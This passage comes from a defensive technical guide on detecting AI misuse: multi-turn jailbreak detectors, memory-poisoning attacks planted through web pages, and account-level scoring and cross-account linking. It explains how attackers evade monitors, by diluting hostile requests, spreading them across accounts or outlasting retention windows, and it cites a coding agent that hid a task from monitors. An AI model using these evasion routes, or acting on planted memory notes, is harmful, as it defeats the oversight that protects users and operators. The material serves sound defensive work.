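The earlier messages mainly prevented false alarms. Part of this benefit may come from the threshold, which Qiu and Li had chosen using complete prompts. A fragment of a conversation looks unlike a complete prompt, so a threshold chosen for single messages might have reduced the benefit. This mismatch can have a large effect. A second classifier, trained on the same embeddings, did better than the first on complete prompts but flagged every conversation in the replay, with or without the earlier messages. Operators should therefore choose thresholds using unfinished conversations. Even with the earlier messages, the first detector flagged 22% of benign conversations, which is far too many for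 blocking.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, carried out at the security company Zscaler on 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 safe conversations. The paper's own detector summarises each turn separately as an embedding. A small second network then compares the summaries, and can also use individual words from any turn.

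| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler's turn summaries, averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Zscaler's full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Llama performed almost the same with access to the whole conversation as without it, although the two versions also had different instructions. Replacing the second network in Zscaler's detector with a plain average of the turn summaries lowered its detection rate by 16.5 percentage points. How a detector combines the turns can evidently matter more than how many it reads. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result by Hills and others (2026), who studied a coding agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed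 the task, while one that kept track of accumulating suspicion caught it.

The comparison with Claude is less informative because Zscaler trained its detector on 98,626 conversations, many from the same collections as the test conversations, while Claude had no such preparation. Zscaler did remove duplicates. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, so an attacker could hide evidence by adding more turns or by placing it late in a long message. If the hypothetical assistant's 100,000 daily requests formed 20,000 conversations, a false-alarm rate of 2.8% would mean about 560 false alarms a day.

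A detector can avoid rereading the transcript by carrying a summary forward. DeepContext, which Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, developed at the security company Highflame, updates a list of numbers after each user message:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old summary and h̃ₜ a proposed new one. The network computes zₜ, which sets the mix of the two separately for each number in the list. This resembles the running sum, except that the network learns what to forget and when. DeepContext reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, compared with 0.67 for both Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, which keep no such summary. It added less than 20 milliseconds of delay. But DeepContext was also trained on its own set of 437,058 conversations, some from the same collections as the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect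 of the summary.

Conversation length could also explain some of the difference. The attacks in that test had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations a median of four, so a detector could gain accuracy just by flagging longer conversations more often.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, found how large such an effect can be. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and tried to predict which would succeed from the path of the conversation. Each message's embedding is a point, and the path runs from one message to the next. One of their measures is directness:

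directness = distance from the first point to the last / total length of the path

A value near 1 means the conversation went almost straight to its destination. Classifiers using this and other measures achieved an AUC of 0.99.

Nearly all of that separation came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Assuming the signals are independent, so that their squared separations add, length accounted for about 95% of the original squared separation.

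The path over the first two turns gave some indication of whether an attack would succeed (AUC 0.61), whereas Llama Guard 4, a content classifier, was at chance (0.49) with the first four. But the study contained no benign conversations, so it doesn't show how well the path distinguishes attacks from ordinary use. Anyone testing a conversation detector should match attacks and benign conversations by length, or report how well length alone distinguishes them.

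In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva, an Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 dialogues with about three attack prompts each, and 185 succeeded. The researchers sorted the attack techniques into seven families. The family that includes gradual escalation had the highest success rate, at 17.2%, compared with 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation.

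GPT-5 then read all the user's messages from 91 of the successful dialogues but recognised only 60 (65.9%) as jailbreak attempts. When its instructions included the researchers' classification of techniques, it recognised 71 (78.0%). The test had no benign dialogues, so the classification may have made GPT-5 more likely to call any dialogue an attack. The researchers also did not test GPT-5 without the earlier messages.

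A detector also has to raise the alarm at a useful moment. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that starts when an agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the action that completes the attacker's goal. In their benchmark, the median window was ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injections. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, yet none of the 17 monitor configurations was good at raising its first alarm inside the window. For the homework tutor, an alarm at the request for a thesis would stop honest pupils, and one after the fifth reply would come too late.

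A pupil who opens a new conversation for each request resets all of these scores, and the operator then needs the account's history.

### How a planted note outlasts its session

Suppose that in session 3 the assistant summarises the recipe page with the hidden line about butter and saves the brand as the user's preference, then in session 9 adds it to a shopping list. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that a detector that examines one session at a time misses such an attack because saving the brand looks like a normal write to memory, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. If the note concerned a supplier's bank details instead of butter, the same sequence could end in a payment.

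Some companies already attempt a mild attack on AI assistants' saved memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional notes. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button on a website opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to websites.

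Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Every prompt it found included wording intended to have a lasting influence, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". This may be partly because the queries Microsoft published search for such words. They could miss a prompt that planted a plain statement of fact.

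### Checks before saving a note

The best time to stop a planted note is before the assistant saves it, while its source is still available. A detector can check where the content came from, whether it is worded as an instruction, and whether the user asked the assistant to save it.

Content from a web page, an email or a tool deserves less trust than text the user typed. But in Microsoft's examples, a link filled in the planted text, so the assistants received it as part of the user's own message. The software around the model must therefore record whether the user typed a prompt or a link supplied it. Otherwise the planted text would pass the check on its source, and the user would seem to have asked for the note.

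A check on wording can catch a note such as "always recommend this shop". Microsoft advises security teams to search links that open an AI assistant for terms such as "remember" and "trusted source". The same search would work poorly on ordinary messages, since honest users write "remember" when they want something saved. It would also miss the note about butter, which is phrased as a fact.

The detector can compare the note with the user's request to check whether the user asked for it. For example, someone who asks for a recipe summary has not asked the assistant to save a brand preference. The assistant could ask for confirmation when the note doesn't match the request, but users who are asked every day will probably start approving notes without reading them.

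*MemSentry* (2026) presents a detector that decides whether to accept each proposed change to memory, send it for review or quarantine it. Quarantine is useful because the assistant can finish the task without the note. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested a defence called AM-Sentry on five agents and four language models, in six configurations that differ in how strictly they limit saving and screen retrieved notes. The tests measured the attacks' success and the agents' usefulness. Both matter because a rule that saves only what the user types would block the recipe page but also discard the departure time in an airline's confirmation email.

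### Provenance records

A provenance record states where a saved note came from. It supplies the link between sessions that the detector in session 9 lacks. For the note about butter, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The user always buys this brand of butter |
| Saved in | Session 3 |
| Source | Recipe page, with its address |
| User's request at the time | Summarise this page |
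| Confirmed by the user | No |
| Derived from other notes | None |

With this record, the detector can trace the supposed preference to a stranger's web page. If someone later identifies the page as malicious, the operator can find and delete every note that came from it in all users' memories.

The record must follow the information when the assistant rewrites it. Suppose that in session 5 the assistant condenses ten notes into a profile of the user's shopping habits. If the profile counts as the assistant's own work, the butter brand has lost its suspicious origin. Taint tracking, an old technique in computer security, prevents this by marking everything that depends on untrusted input. A simple rule is

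trust in a new note = lowest trust among its sources

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) uses a defence called SENTINEL, which combines provenance labels, taint tracking and a check for entries that imitate the agent's own reasoning. The lowest-trust rule can be too strict, because one doubtful source makes a whole profile doubtful. Keeping notes separate, or at least recording the source of each statement in the profile, reduces this problem.

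The surrounding software should write each note's provenance record, because a model that has just read a malicious page might enter a false source. The software can also attach a cryptographic code, computed with a secret key, that reveals any later change to the note or its record. According to *MemSentry*, a defence called SMSR uses codes of this kind. The codes don't show whether a note is true, since a user can save an honest colleague's false statement with an accurate record of its source.

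*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) relies on such records in systems where several agents share information. It checks a note when an agent saves or retrieves it, when the system moves it somewhere more lasting or influential, and when another agent reuses it. The paper reports better results under attack in five test settings, but acknowledges that the defence could be defeated by forged records or by notes that stay just below its thresholds at every check. In one setting, the researchers filled in part of the records using their knowledge of which agents were attackers. An operator would not have that information, so that result probably overstates the protection.

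### Checks when the agent reads a note

Some planted notes will get past the first checks, so the detector should also examine notes when the agent retrieves them. At that point, it has access to the user's request and the agent's planned action. It can compare each retrieved note with other notes, check whether the note is relevant to the request, and test how it changes the agent's plan.

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the lines of reasoning that an agent would follow if it relied on each retrieved note. It treats one that departs from the consensus as a sign of poisoning. For example, if three notes about groceries lead the agent to pick the cheapest butter and a fourth leads it to pick a particular brand, the fourth is suspect. A-MemGuard also stores these anomalies in a separate memory as lessons for later decisions.

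*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15%. These figures are second-hand and call for some caution, because the survey says A-MemGuard checks notes before saving them, whereas *MemSentry* describes it as comparing notes the agent has already retrieved.

Checking whether notes agree is also only as reliable as the notes themselves. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants few entries but fails when the attacker floods the memory with consistent ones, because the false entries then become the consensus. Stressing this weakness helps the paper's case for its own rival defence, but the weakness follows from the method, since three planted notes about butter would outnumber two genuine ones.

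When there is only one note on a subject, there is nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, addresses this case in its version of A-MemGuard, which it adapted to its own agents. This version quarantines a note if a judge labels it anomalous or its divergence score exceeds 0.5. When there is only one note, it skips the check and records that it did so, rather than marking the note as safe. This is sensible because another check can still examine the note.

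Legitimate notes can also contradict each other. If a user becomes vegan, their new preference will conflict with years of saved notes about cheese, and a consensus check may quarantine the only note that is up to date. Provenance helps here because it shows that the user typed the new preference. It can also expose notes planted in bulk. If five notes praising one brand all come from the same web page, they should count as one opinion. MEMSHIELD, another defence described in *MemSentry*, looks for groups of retrieved notes that arrived close together, came from the same writer or share a context, and leaves borderline cases to an LLM judge.

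A relevance check tests whether a saved note bears on the request. A note about which butter the user prefers is relevant to a shopping list but not to a question about mortgages. A note planted to influence many decisions may turn up under many unrelated subjects, and the detector can count how often this happens. The check will miss a false note that is relevant, such as a false butter preference used for a shopping list.

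The effect of saved notes on the planned action matters most when the agent can spend money or send messages. The detector can have the agent plan the task twice, once with all retrieved notes and once without the outside notes that the user never confirmed. If the two plans are the same, the doubtful notes are harmless for this task. If the payment recipient differs, the agent should stop and ask the user, naming the source of the note. SMSR uses a related method that leaves out randomly chosen notes and combines the verdicts from several attempts. Planning twice roughly doubles the computation needed for planning, so we would reserve it for actions that are difficult to undo. For a low-risk choice such as a brand of butter, the shopping list could just mention that the brand came from a recipe page.

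## Tracking one account over time

An account history records one account's requests and scores across its sessions. If a pupil spreads a forbidden essay over several conversations, the operator can still find the parts there. The history can also help separate attackers from honest users who send identical text.

### What to record

Each item below can be a signal, but each also has a harmless explanation.

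| Behaviour | Why it is informative | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and near misses | Someone probing the safeguards runs into them more often | The user works in security or medicine |
| Rewordings of a refused request | Attackers keep trying until a version works | The refusal was a mistake |
| Request rate | Scripts send more requests, at all hours | A company has connected its own software |
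| Change from the account's own past | Somebody else may be using the account | The user has a new job |
| Account age | Attackers replace the accounts they lose | Every user was new once |
| Payment and network data | The card may be stolen, or the address may be known from earlier abuse | The user shares a university network or uses a VPN |

Repeated rewordings of a refused request are probably the clearest sign of an attack in an account's history. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The detector can recognise the variations by comparing the embedding of each new request with those of the account's recently refused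 requests, just as it compares requests with those in an attack store. It should count the attempts at each refused request separately. A pupil might rephrase a chemistry question twice after a mistaken refusal, but 200 versions in an afternoon probably come from a script.

The operator should record an account's total requests as well as its refusals, since ten refusals in 20 requests are much more suspicious than ten in 2,000. The operator should also record whether the flagged text came from the user or from a page, email or file. Otherwise, a user who regularly opens a hostile web page could build up a bad record just by reading it.

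Account age is easy to overrate. Suppose 60% of hostile accounts are less than a week old, compared with 6% of ordinary ones. A new account then has a likelihood ratio of 10 for being hostile. If one account in 1,000 is hostile overall, about one new account in 100 is hostile, and the other 99 belong to honest people trying out the service.

### The account's past and similar users

A number such as 90 requests a day is unusual only by comparison with something. One candidate is the account's own past:

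deviation = (today's value − the account's average) / the account's usual variation

If an account averages 40 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 requests is 5 standard deviations above average. That would almost never happen under a normal distribution, but people's use of software has many more extreme days than that distribution predicts. We would therefore check how often ordinary accounts reach 5 standard deviations before treating it as rare.

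The account can instead be compared with a group of similar users, such as other schools or other companies on the same plan. The formula is the same but uses the group's average and variation. The two comparisons detect different things.

| | Usual for similar users | Unusual for similar users |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual for this account** | Ordinary use, or an attacker who blends in | A security trainer, or an account that has been hostile from the start |
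| **Unusual for this account** | A new project, or a thief with ordinary-looking requests | A change of profession, or a thief with conspicuous requests |

Comparing an account with its own past is a better way to find a stolen account than comparing it with other users. According to Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved stolen credentials of business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. But an account that attacks from its first day has no earlier harmless behaviour to compare with, so only the comparison with other users can expose it.

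An attacker can also raise an account's baseline gradually. If the detector recalculates the average every week and tolerates growth of 20%, an account can increase its activity more than a hundredfold in half a year without triggering an alarm. Comparing each week with a baseline from several months ago, as well as with the previous week, detects this slow increase. The operator should exclude days that reviewers have confirmed as hostile from the baseline, or the attack will count as normal activity.

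Whether an account looks unusual also depends on the peer group it is compared with. A security trainer stands out among teachers but not among security companies. Narrower groups describe their members better, but they contain fewer accounts, so one hostile account can distort the average.

### New accounts

A new account has almost no past, so its first few requests can produce absurd statistics. If the classifier flags one of its first two requests, its flag rate is 50%. A common remedy is to start every account with an imaginary history typical of its peer group. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of ordinary users' requests, and the operator gives each account the equivalent of 100 such requests:

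estimated flag rate = (flags + 5) / (requests + 100)

The account with one flag in two requests now has an estimated rate of 5.9%. For an account with 80 flags in 400 requests, the estimate is 17%, close to the observed 20%, because its real history outweighs the imaginary one. The larger the imaginary history, the more requests it takes for an account's own record to outweigh it.

Until then, the operator can limit what a new account may do, for example by capping its daily requests or withholding tools that send emails. These limits inconvenience honest newcomers only slightly, and the operator doesn't have to accuse anyone to apply them. The operator should lift them after a period of ordinary use rather than a fixed number of days, because an attacker can register accounts and leave them idle until they look established.

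### Adding up the evidence

Suppose one account in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier flags 20% of a hostile account's requests but 5% of an ordinary account's. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and a request without a flag has one of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. If the requests are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds after n requests = 1/999 × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The calculation is easier with logarithms. Each flag adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the account's score, and each request without a flag subtracts 0.17. The score must rise by ln 999 = 6.91 to reach even odds. A hostile request adds 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.14 on average, so reaching even odds takes about 49 such requests. An account with ten flags in 50 requests has odds of about 1.1 to 1 of being hostile.

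Even odds that an account is malicious justify a closer look but not a ban, since half of the accounts that just reach this threshold are innocent. Stricter thresholds require few additional requests. The last column of the table uses the general result that an ordinary account's combined likelihood ratio has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K, however long the operator watches the account.

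| Odds required | Requests needed on average | Ordinary accounts that ever reach them, per million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 49 | At most 1,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 65 | At most 111 |
| 99 to 1 | 82 | At most 10 |

These figures depend on the independence assumption that, within each group, a flag on one request does not change the chance of a flag on the next. Real requests often violate it. Suppose a company's software inserts customers' questions into a template that contains a suspicious phrase, and the classifier flags the first ten requests. The formula multiplies the odds that the account is hostile by 4 ten times, to about 1,050 to 1. But the same phrase caused all ten flags, so they should count as little more than one, and one flag raises the odds only to 4 to 999.

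The operator can reduce this error by counting near-identical requests once. Repeatedly rewording a refused request is itself evidence, but the operator should measure one likelihood ratio for the whole pattern instead of multiplying the ratios for the individual requests.

The calculation also assumes that all ordinary accounts have the same flag rate. The score rises on average for any account with a rate above 11%. An honest security trainer with a rate of 12% would reach even odds after about 460 requests. More data would make the operator more certain of the wrong conclusion. The limits in the table's last column don't protect such users.

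### Hiding an attack among harmless requests

Attackers can exploit the same arithmetic by mixing attack requests with ordinary ones. If only one request in ten belongs to the attack, the classifier flags 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% of the account's requests, and the score falls by 0.07 per request on average. After 100 requests, including ten attack requests, the odds that the account is hostile are about 1 to 1.2 million, far lower than when the account opened. The score rises only if more than about 40% of the requests belong to the attack.

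Resetting the score to its starting value whenever it falls lower would stop years of innocent use from protecting a stolen account. It would not solve this problem, because the score would still tend to fall between resets. Choosing likelihood ratios for exactly this mixture helps in principle, but a flag rate of 6.5% is so close to 5% that it would take about 3,200 requests, 320 of them hostile, to reach even odds that the account is hostile. The detector needs to pick out the suspicious requests and consider them together.

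*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of doing this. The test required harmful questions that a well-guarded model refuses and a weaker, unguarded model cannot answer, since an attacker would have no reason to split up an easier question. A language model wrote 4,800 candidates, and 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed the filters. In the revised version of the paper, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split them into innocuous parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these answers were lucky guesses.

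The parts were hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard 3 distinguished them from parts of permitted questions with an AUC of 0.60. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76. The same training raised the AUC for jailbreak prompts from 0.71 to 0.89.

#### The rolling window

The obvious way to add context is to show a classifier the account's latest requests. Image recognition researchers have used a similar idea. An attacker who can only send pictures to a classifier and see its answers may alter one picture slightly and repeatedly until the classifier misreads it. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Chen, Carlini and Wagner detected such series by comparing each new picture with a sliding window of earlier ones. Later systems made the comparison faster and tried to reduce false alarms, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that an attack published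 by Feng and others in 2023 adapts to such detectors and still defeats a later one with adjustable thresholds.

The method also applies to Best-of-N jailbreaking, where the attacker sends near copies. It is less suitable for decomposition attacks, because a request for a thesis and a request for a sample paragraph may have little wording in common. A classifier for these attacks has to determine whether the requests in the window belong to one task.

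Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues limited their window to fewer than 100 requests so that it would fit into the classifier's input. The window worked well when half of the attacker's requests were harmful, but it failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed earlier steps of the attack out of the window. For example, a window of 50 requests never contains two steps if the attacker sends 50 harmless requests between steps.

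#### The buffer of most suspicious requests

Their alternative keeps requests according to suspicion instead of age:

1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores every request on its own.
2. The system keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
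4. If the label is "harmful", the system refuses the user's further requests.

A harmless request can displace a high-scoring one only if it scores higher. After 400 requests from the account with one hostile request in ten, the classifier has flagged about 26, of which eight belong to the attack. An ordinary account with the same number of requests has about 20 flagged. The difference is weak evidence of an attack, but a model given all the flagged requests may detect that eight of them concern the same task.

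This may explain why the more capable model gained more. With the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama Guard's AUC for single requests is also 0.76, so the comparison seems to be between ranking requests and ranking users. If so, part of the gain would come from having more evidence about each user.

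Dilution remains a problem even with the buffer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues report that adding harmless requests still increased false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried. One reason is that longer histories contain more false flags. An ordinary account has about two flagged requests after 40 requests and about twenty after 400, so its buffer looks worse every month even though the user's behaviour hasn't changed. We would compare each buffer with those of ordinary accounts that have sent a similar number of requests.

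The simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. The "benign" requests were parts of questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the guarded models answer them without refusing. Most people never ask anything so close to a forbidden subject, so ordinary traffic should be easier to clear. But the researchers assembled each history by random sampling, whereas a real toxicologist asks related questions for weeks, which may look more like a divided task. AUC also doesn't measure whether detection comes early enough to stop attackers before they finish, which was the stated aim.

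The researchers consider the buffer's overhead fairly low because it needs one extra model call per request. An operator can avoid most of these calls by running the reader only when the buffer changes. For example, if an account's scores show no trend, its 401st request has about a 7% chance of entering the top 30.

#### Using a whole session

A session can provide useful history long before an account has made hundreds of requests. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues at the security company Lakera, studies defences that use this history. It draws on 279,000 attack prompts from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. The paper models attackers and legitimate users separately and allows each to send a series of messages, so that a defence can respond to earlier attempts. It found that these adaptive defences were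 effective, as were combining several defences and restricting an application to a narrow purpose.

They also used data from benign users, because a defence can make a service worse without blocking anybody. For example, a system prompt that warns the model about attacks may make its answers less useful. The game is still a favourable setting for session history, because its players came to attack and have little reason to mix in harmless requests. Decomposition attacks are so hard to find because they are diluted with such requests.

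### Shared accounts, wrongful bans and appeals

An account may represent a household, a school or a company whose software serves thousands of people. Its history then mixes requests from honest and hostile users, which can hide an attack just as deliberate dilution does. If one pupil in a class of 30 attacks the homework tutor through the class account, the other 29 pupils' requests help hide the attack. If the operator notices it and closes the account, the whole class loses access.

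The operator can ask business customers to send a pseudonymous identifier for each end user, such as a random code that only the customer can connect to a name, so that each person has a separate history. Anthropic advises companies that build on its models to have people review flagged prompts and to restrict or remove users with high violation rates. The estimate used for new accounts also helps here, because a raw violation rate would single out people who have sent very few requests.

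False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Security trainers, nurses who ask about overdoses and people who write in a language the classifier handles badly may all be flagged more often than average. Network data can also cause false alarms for travellers and people who use a VPN to avoid censorship. The operator should measure false alarms separately for such groups. A service with an average false alarm rate of 1% could have a rate of 10% for one profession, and those users would receive most of the wrongful bans.

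An operator that closes an account should tell the user the general reason and let them appeal to a person. That reviewer needs to see the requests that raised the score as well as the score, and should know how often the system flags people in the same line of work. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should remove the mistaken flags from the account's history. Otherwise, the next false alarm may get the account closed again.

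European law requires something similar in many cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their behaviour and reliability, and an account score can easily fit that definition. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, but even then people must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

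Losing access to a model plausibly has a significant effect on a business that depends on it, but losing a free chatbot may not be significant. Having a person review bans may not satisfy the law if the reviewer approves every recommended ban. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

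### What to keep and who may read it

The regulation also requires operators to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, whereas a detector benefits from collecting more data and keeping it longer. The buffer limits the stored text to 30 requests per user, but these are the requests that a user would least want a stranger to read.

Thirty days is a common retention period. By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models, including for business customers who had previously used its models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep the text.

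A patient attacker can outlast this period. In the worked example, a hostile account that sends one request a day accumulates 30 requests before the oldest is deleted, and the estimated odds that it is hostile reach only about 66 to 999, a probability of 6%. The operator could keep the number of requests and flags for longer than the text, since these two numbers reveal much less about a person. But nobody can check whether a flag was mistaken once the text is gone. We would keep the relevant requests when the operator restricts an account, and delete them once the time for an appeal has passed.

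A provider can store conversations but let very few people read them. Under the June policy, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for more than 30 days.

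### Monitoring without access for the provider's staff

Many companies still objected to this policy, especially in regulated industries. A bank may have promised its clients that no outsider will store their data. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed systems that analyse requests together while the customer keeps control of the text.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately, whereas the new system looks for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the company opened a public beta on 23 November.

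| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's own cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage with the customer's encryption keys |
| What the provider learns | That there is an alert, with monitoring metadata but no text | The category and severity of the alert |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" with the type of harm and the identifiers of flagged transcripts | The full alert |
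| Who investigates | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer, who can share text with OpenAI to support an appeal |

Anthropic's automated monitoring searches a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Because the window is set by time rather than by number of requests, an attacker can't push evidence out of storage by sending harmless requests, but can wait for it to expire. The monitoring software must also select which of a month's requests to analyse together, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how this is done.

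According to Abdullahi, the beta also excludes some activity from monitoring, including uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and the session data of Anthropic's managed agents. An attacker would presumably prefer these routes, so a customer who permits them needs other checks.

The customer's security team has to respond to a Safety Case within seven days. This may be difficult if the team doesn't have its own copy of the conversations. The stored records are in a protected format that the team cannot read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

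OpenAI's privacy commitments have exceptions. Its staff review images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings. For certain models, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged text and have people read it.

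Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so customers cannot yet tell how many attacks these systems find or how much work the alerts will cause. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, also names appeals as a challenge of such designs. The provider cannot check a disputed alert unless the customer hands over the text, which the customer may have promised its own clients not to do.

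Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense when an employee misuses the model or someone steals the company's credentials, because the company wants to find the culprit. It works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive the warning about its own operation, and the provider would have to decide, without seeing any prompts, whether to close the account.

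## Linking requests across many accounts

An account history is useful only if it contains enough of the attack. In the earlier example, it takes about 49 hostile requests to bring an account to even odds. An attacker who sends 50 requests from one account reaches that point, but sending two from each of 25 accounts raises each account's score by only 0.28 on average, well below the 6.91 required for even odds.

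Some real campaigns spread their requests almost as thinly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes several cases of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. The last column of the table shows the reported traffic divided evenly among the accounts.

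| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A check on request rates might flag the accounts in the first two rows, but six or 13 requests a day is ordinary use. Moonshot's requests would also have looked ordinary one at a time because, according to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's own customers, who believed Moonshot's model was answering them. Anthropic made these attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

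To find such campaigns, the operator has to link the accounts. The accounts may share identifying details, such as a payment card or network address, or their requests may have similar content.

### Identity traces

Each trace can connect an attacker's accounts, but honest people's accounts share the same traces for harmless reasons.

| Trace | Why an attacker's accounts share it | Why honest accounts share it |
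|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One person pays for all of them | A company or family card |
| Network address | They use the same servers or proxy | An office, a university or a VPN |
| Device and software details | The same script runs them all | A computer lab or a popular app |
| Timing | One program hands out the work | A lesson, a shift or a deadline |

All but the device details appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a February post about three earlier campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, as if a program were spreading the load among them. Anthropic traced requests to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata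 matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch by thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts would be a useful timing signal.

Attackers can avoid many of these traces. The September report describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, attributed to Alibaba, that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. In the February cases, Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to recognise.

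Coincidences are also more common than they seem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some trace, about 500,000 pairs will share it by accident. If the operator also requires a match on a second trace that is equally rare and independent of the first, the expected number of accidental pairs falls to 0.5. Sharing a rare trace is therefore much stronger evidence of a link than sharing a common one, and sharing two rare traces is far stronger evidence than sharing one, provided that the two don't have the same cause.

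### A monitor that groups requests by content

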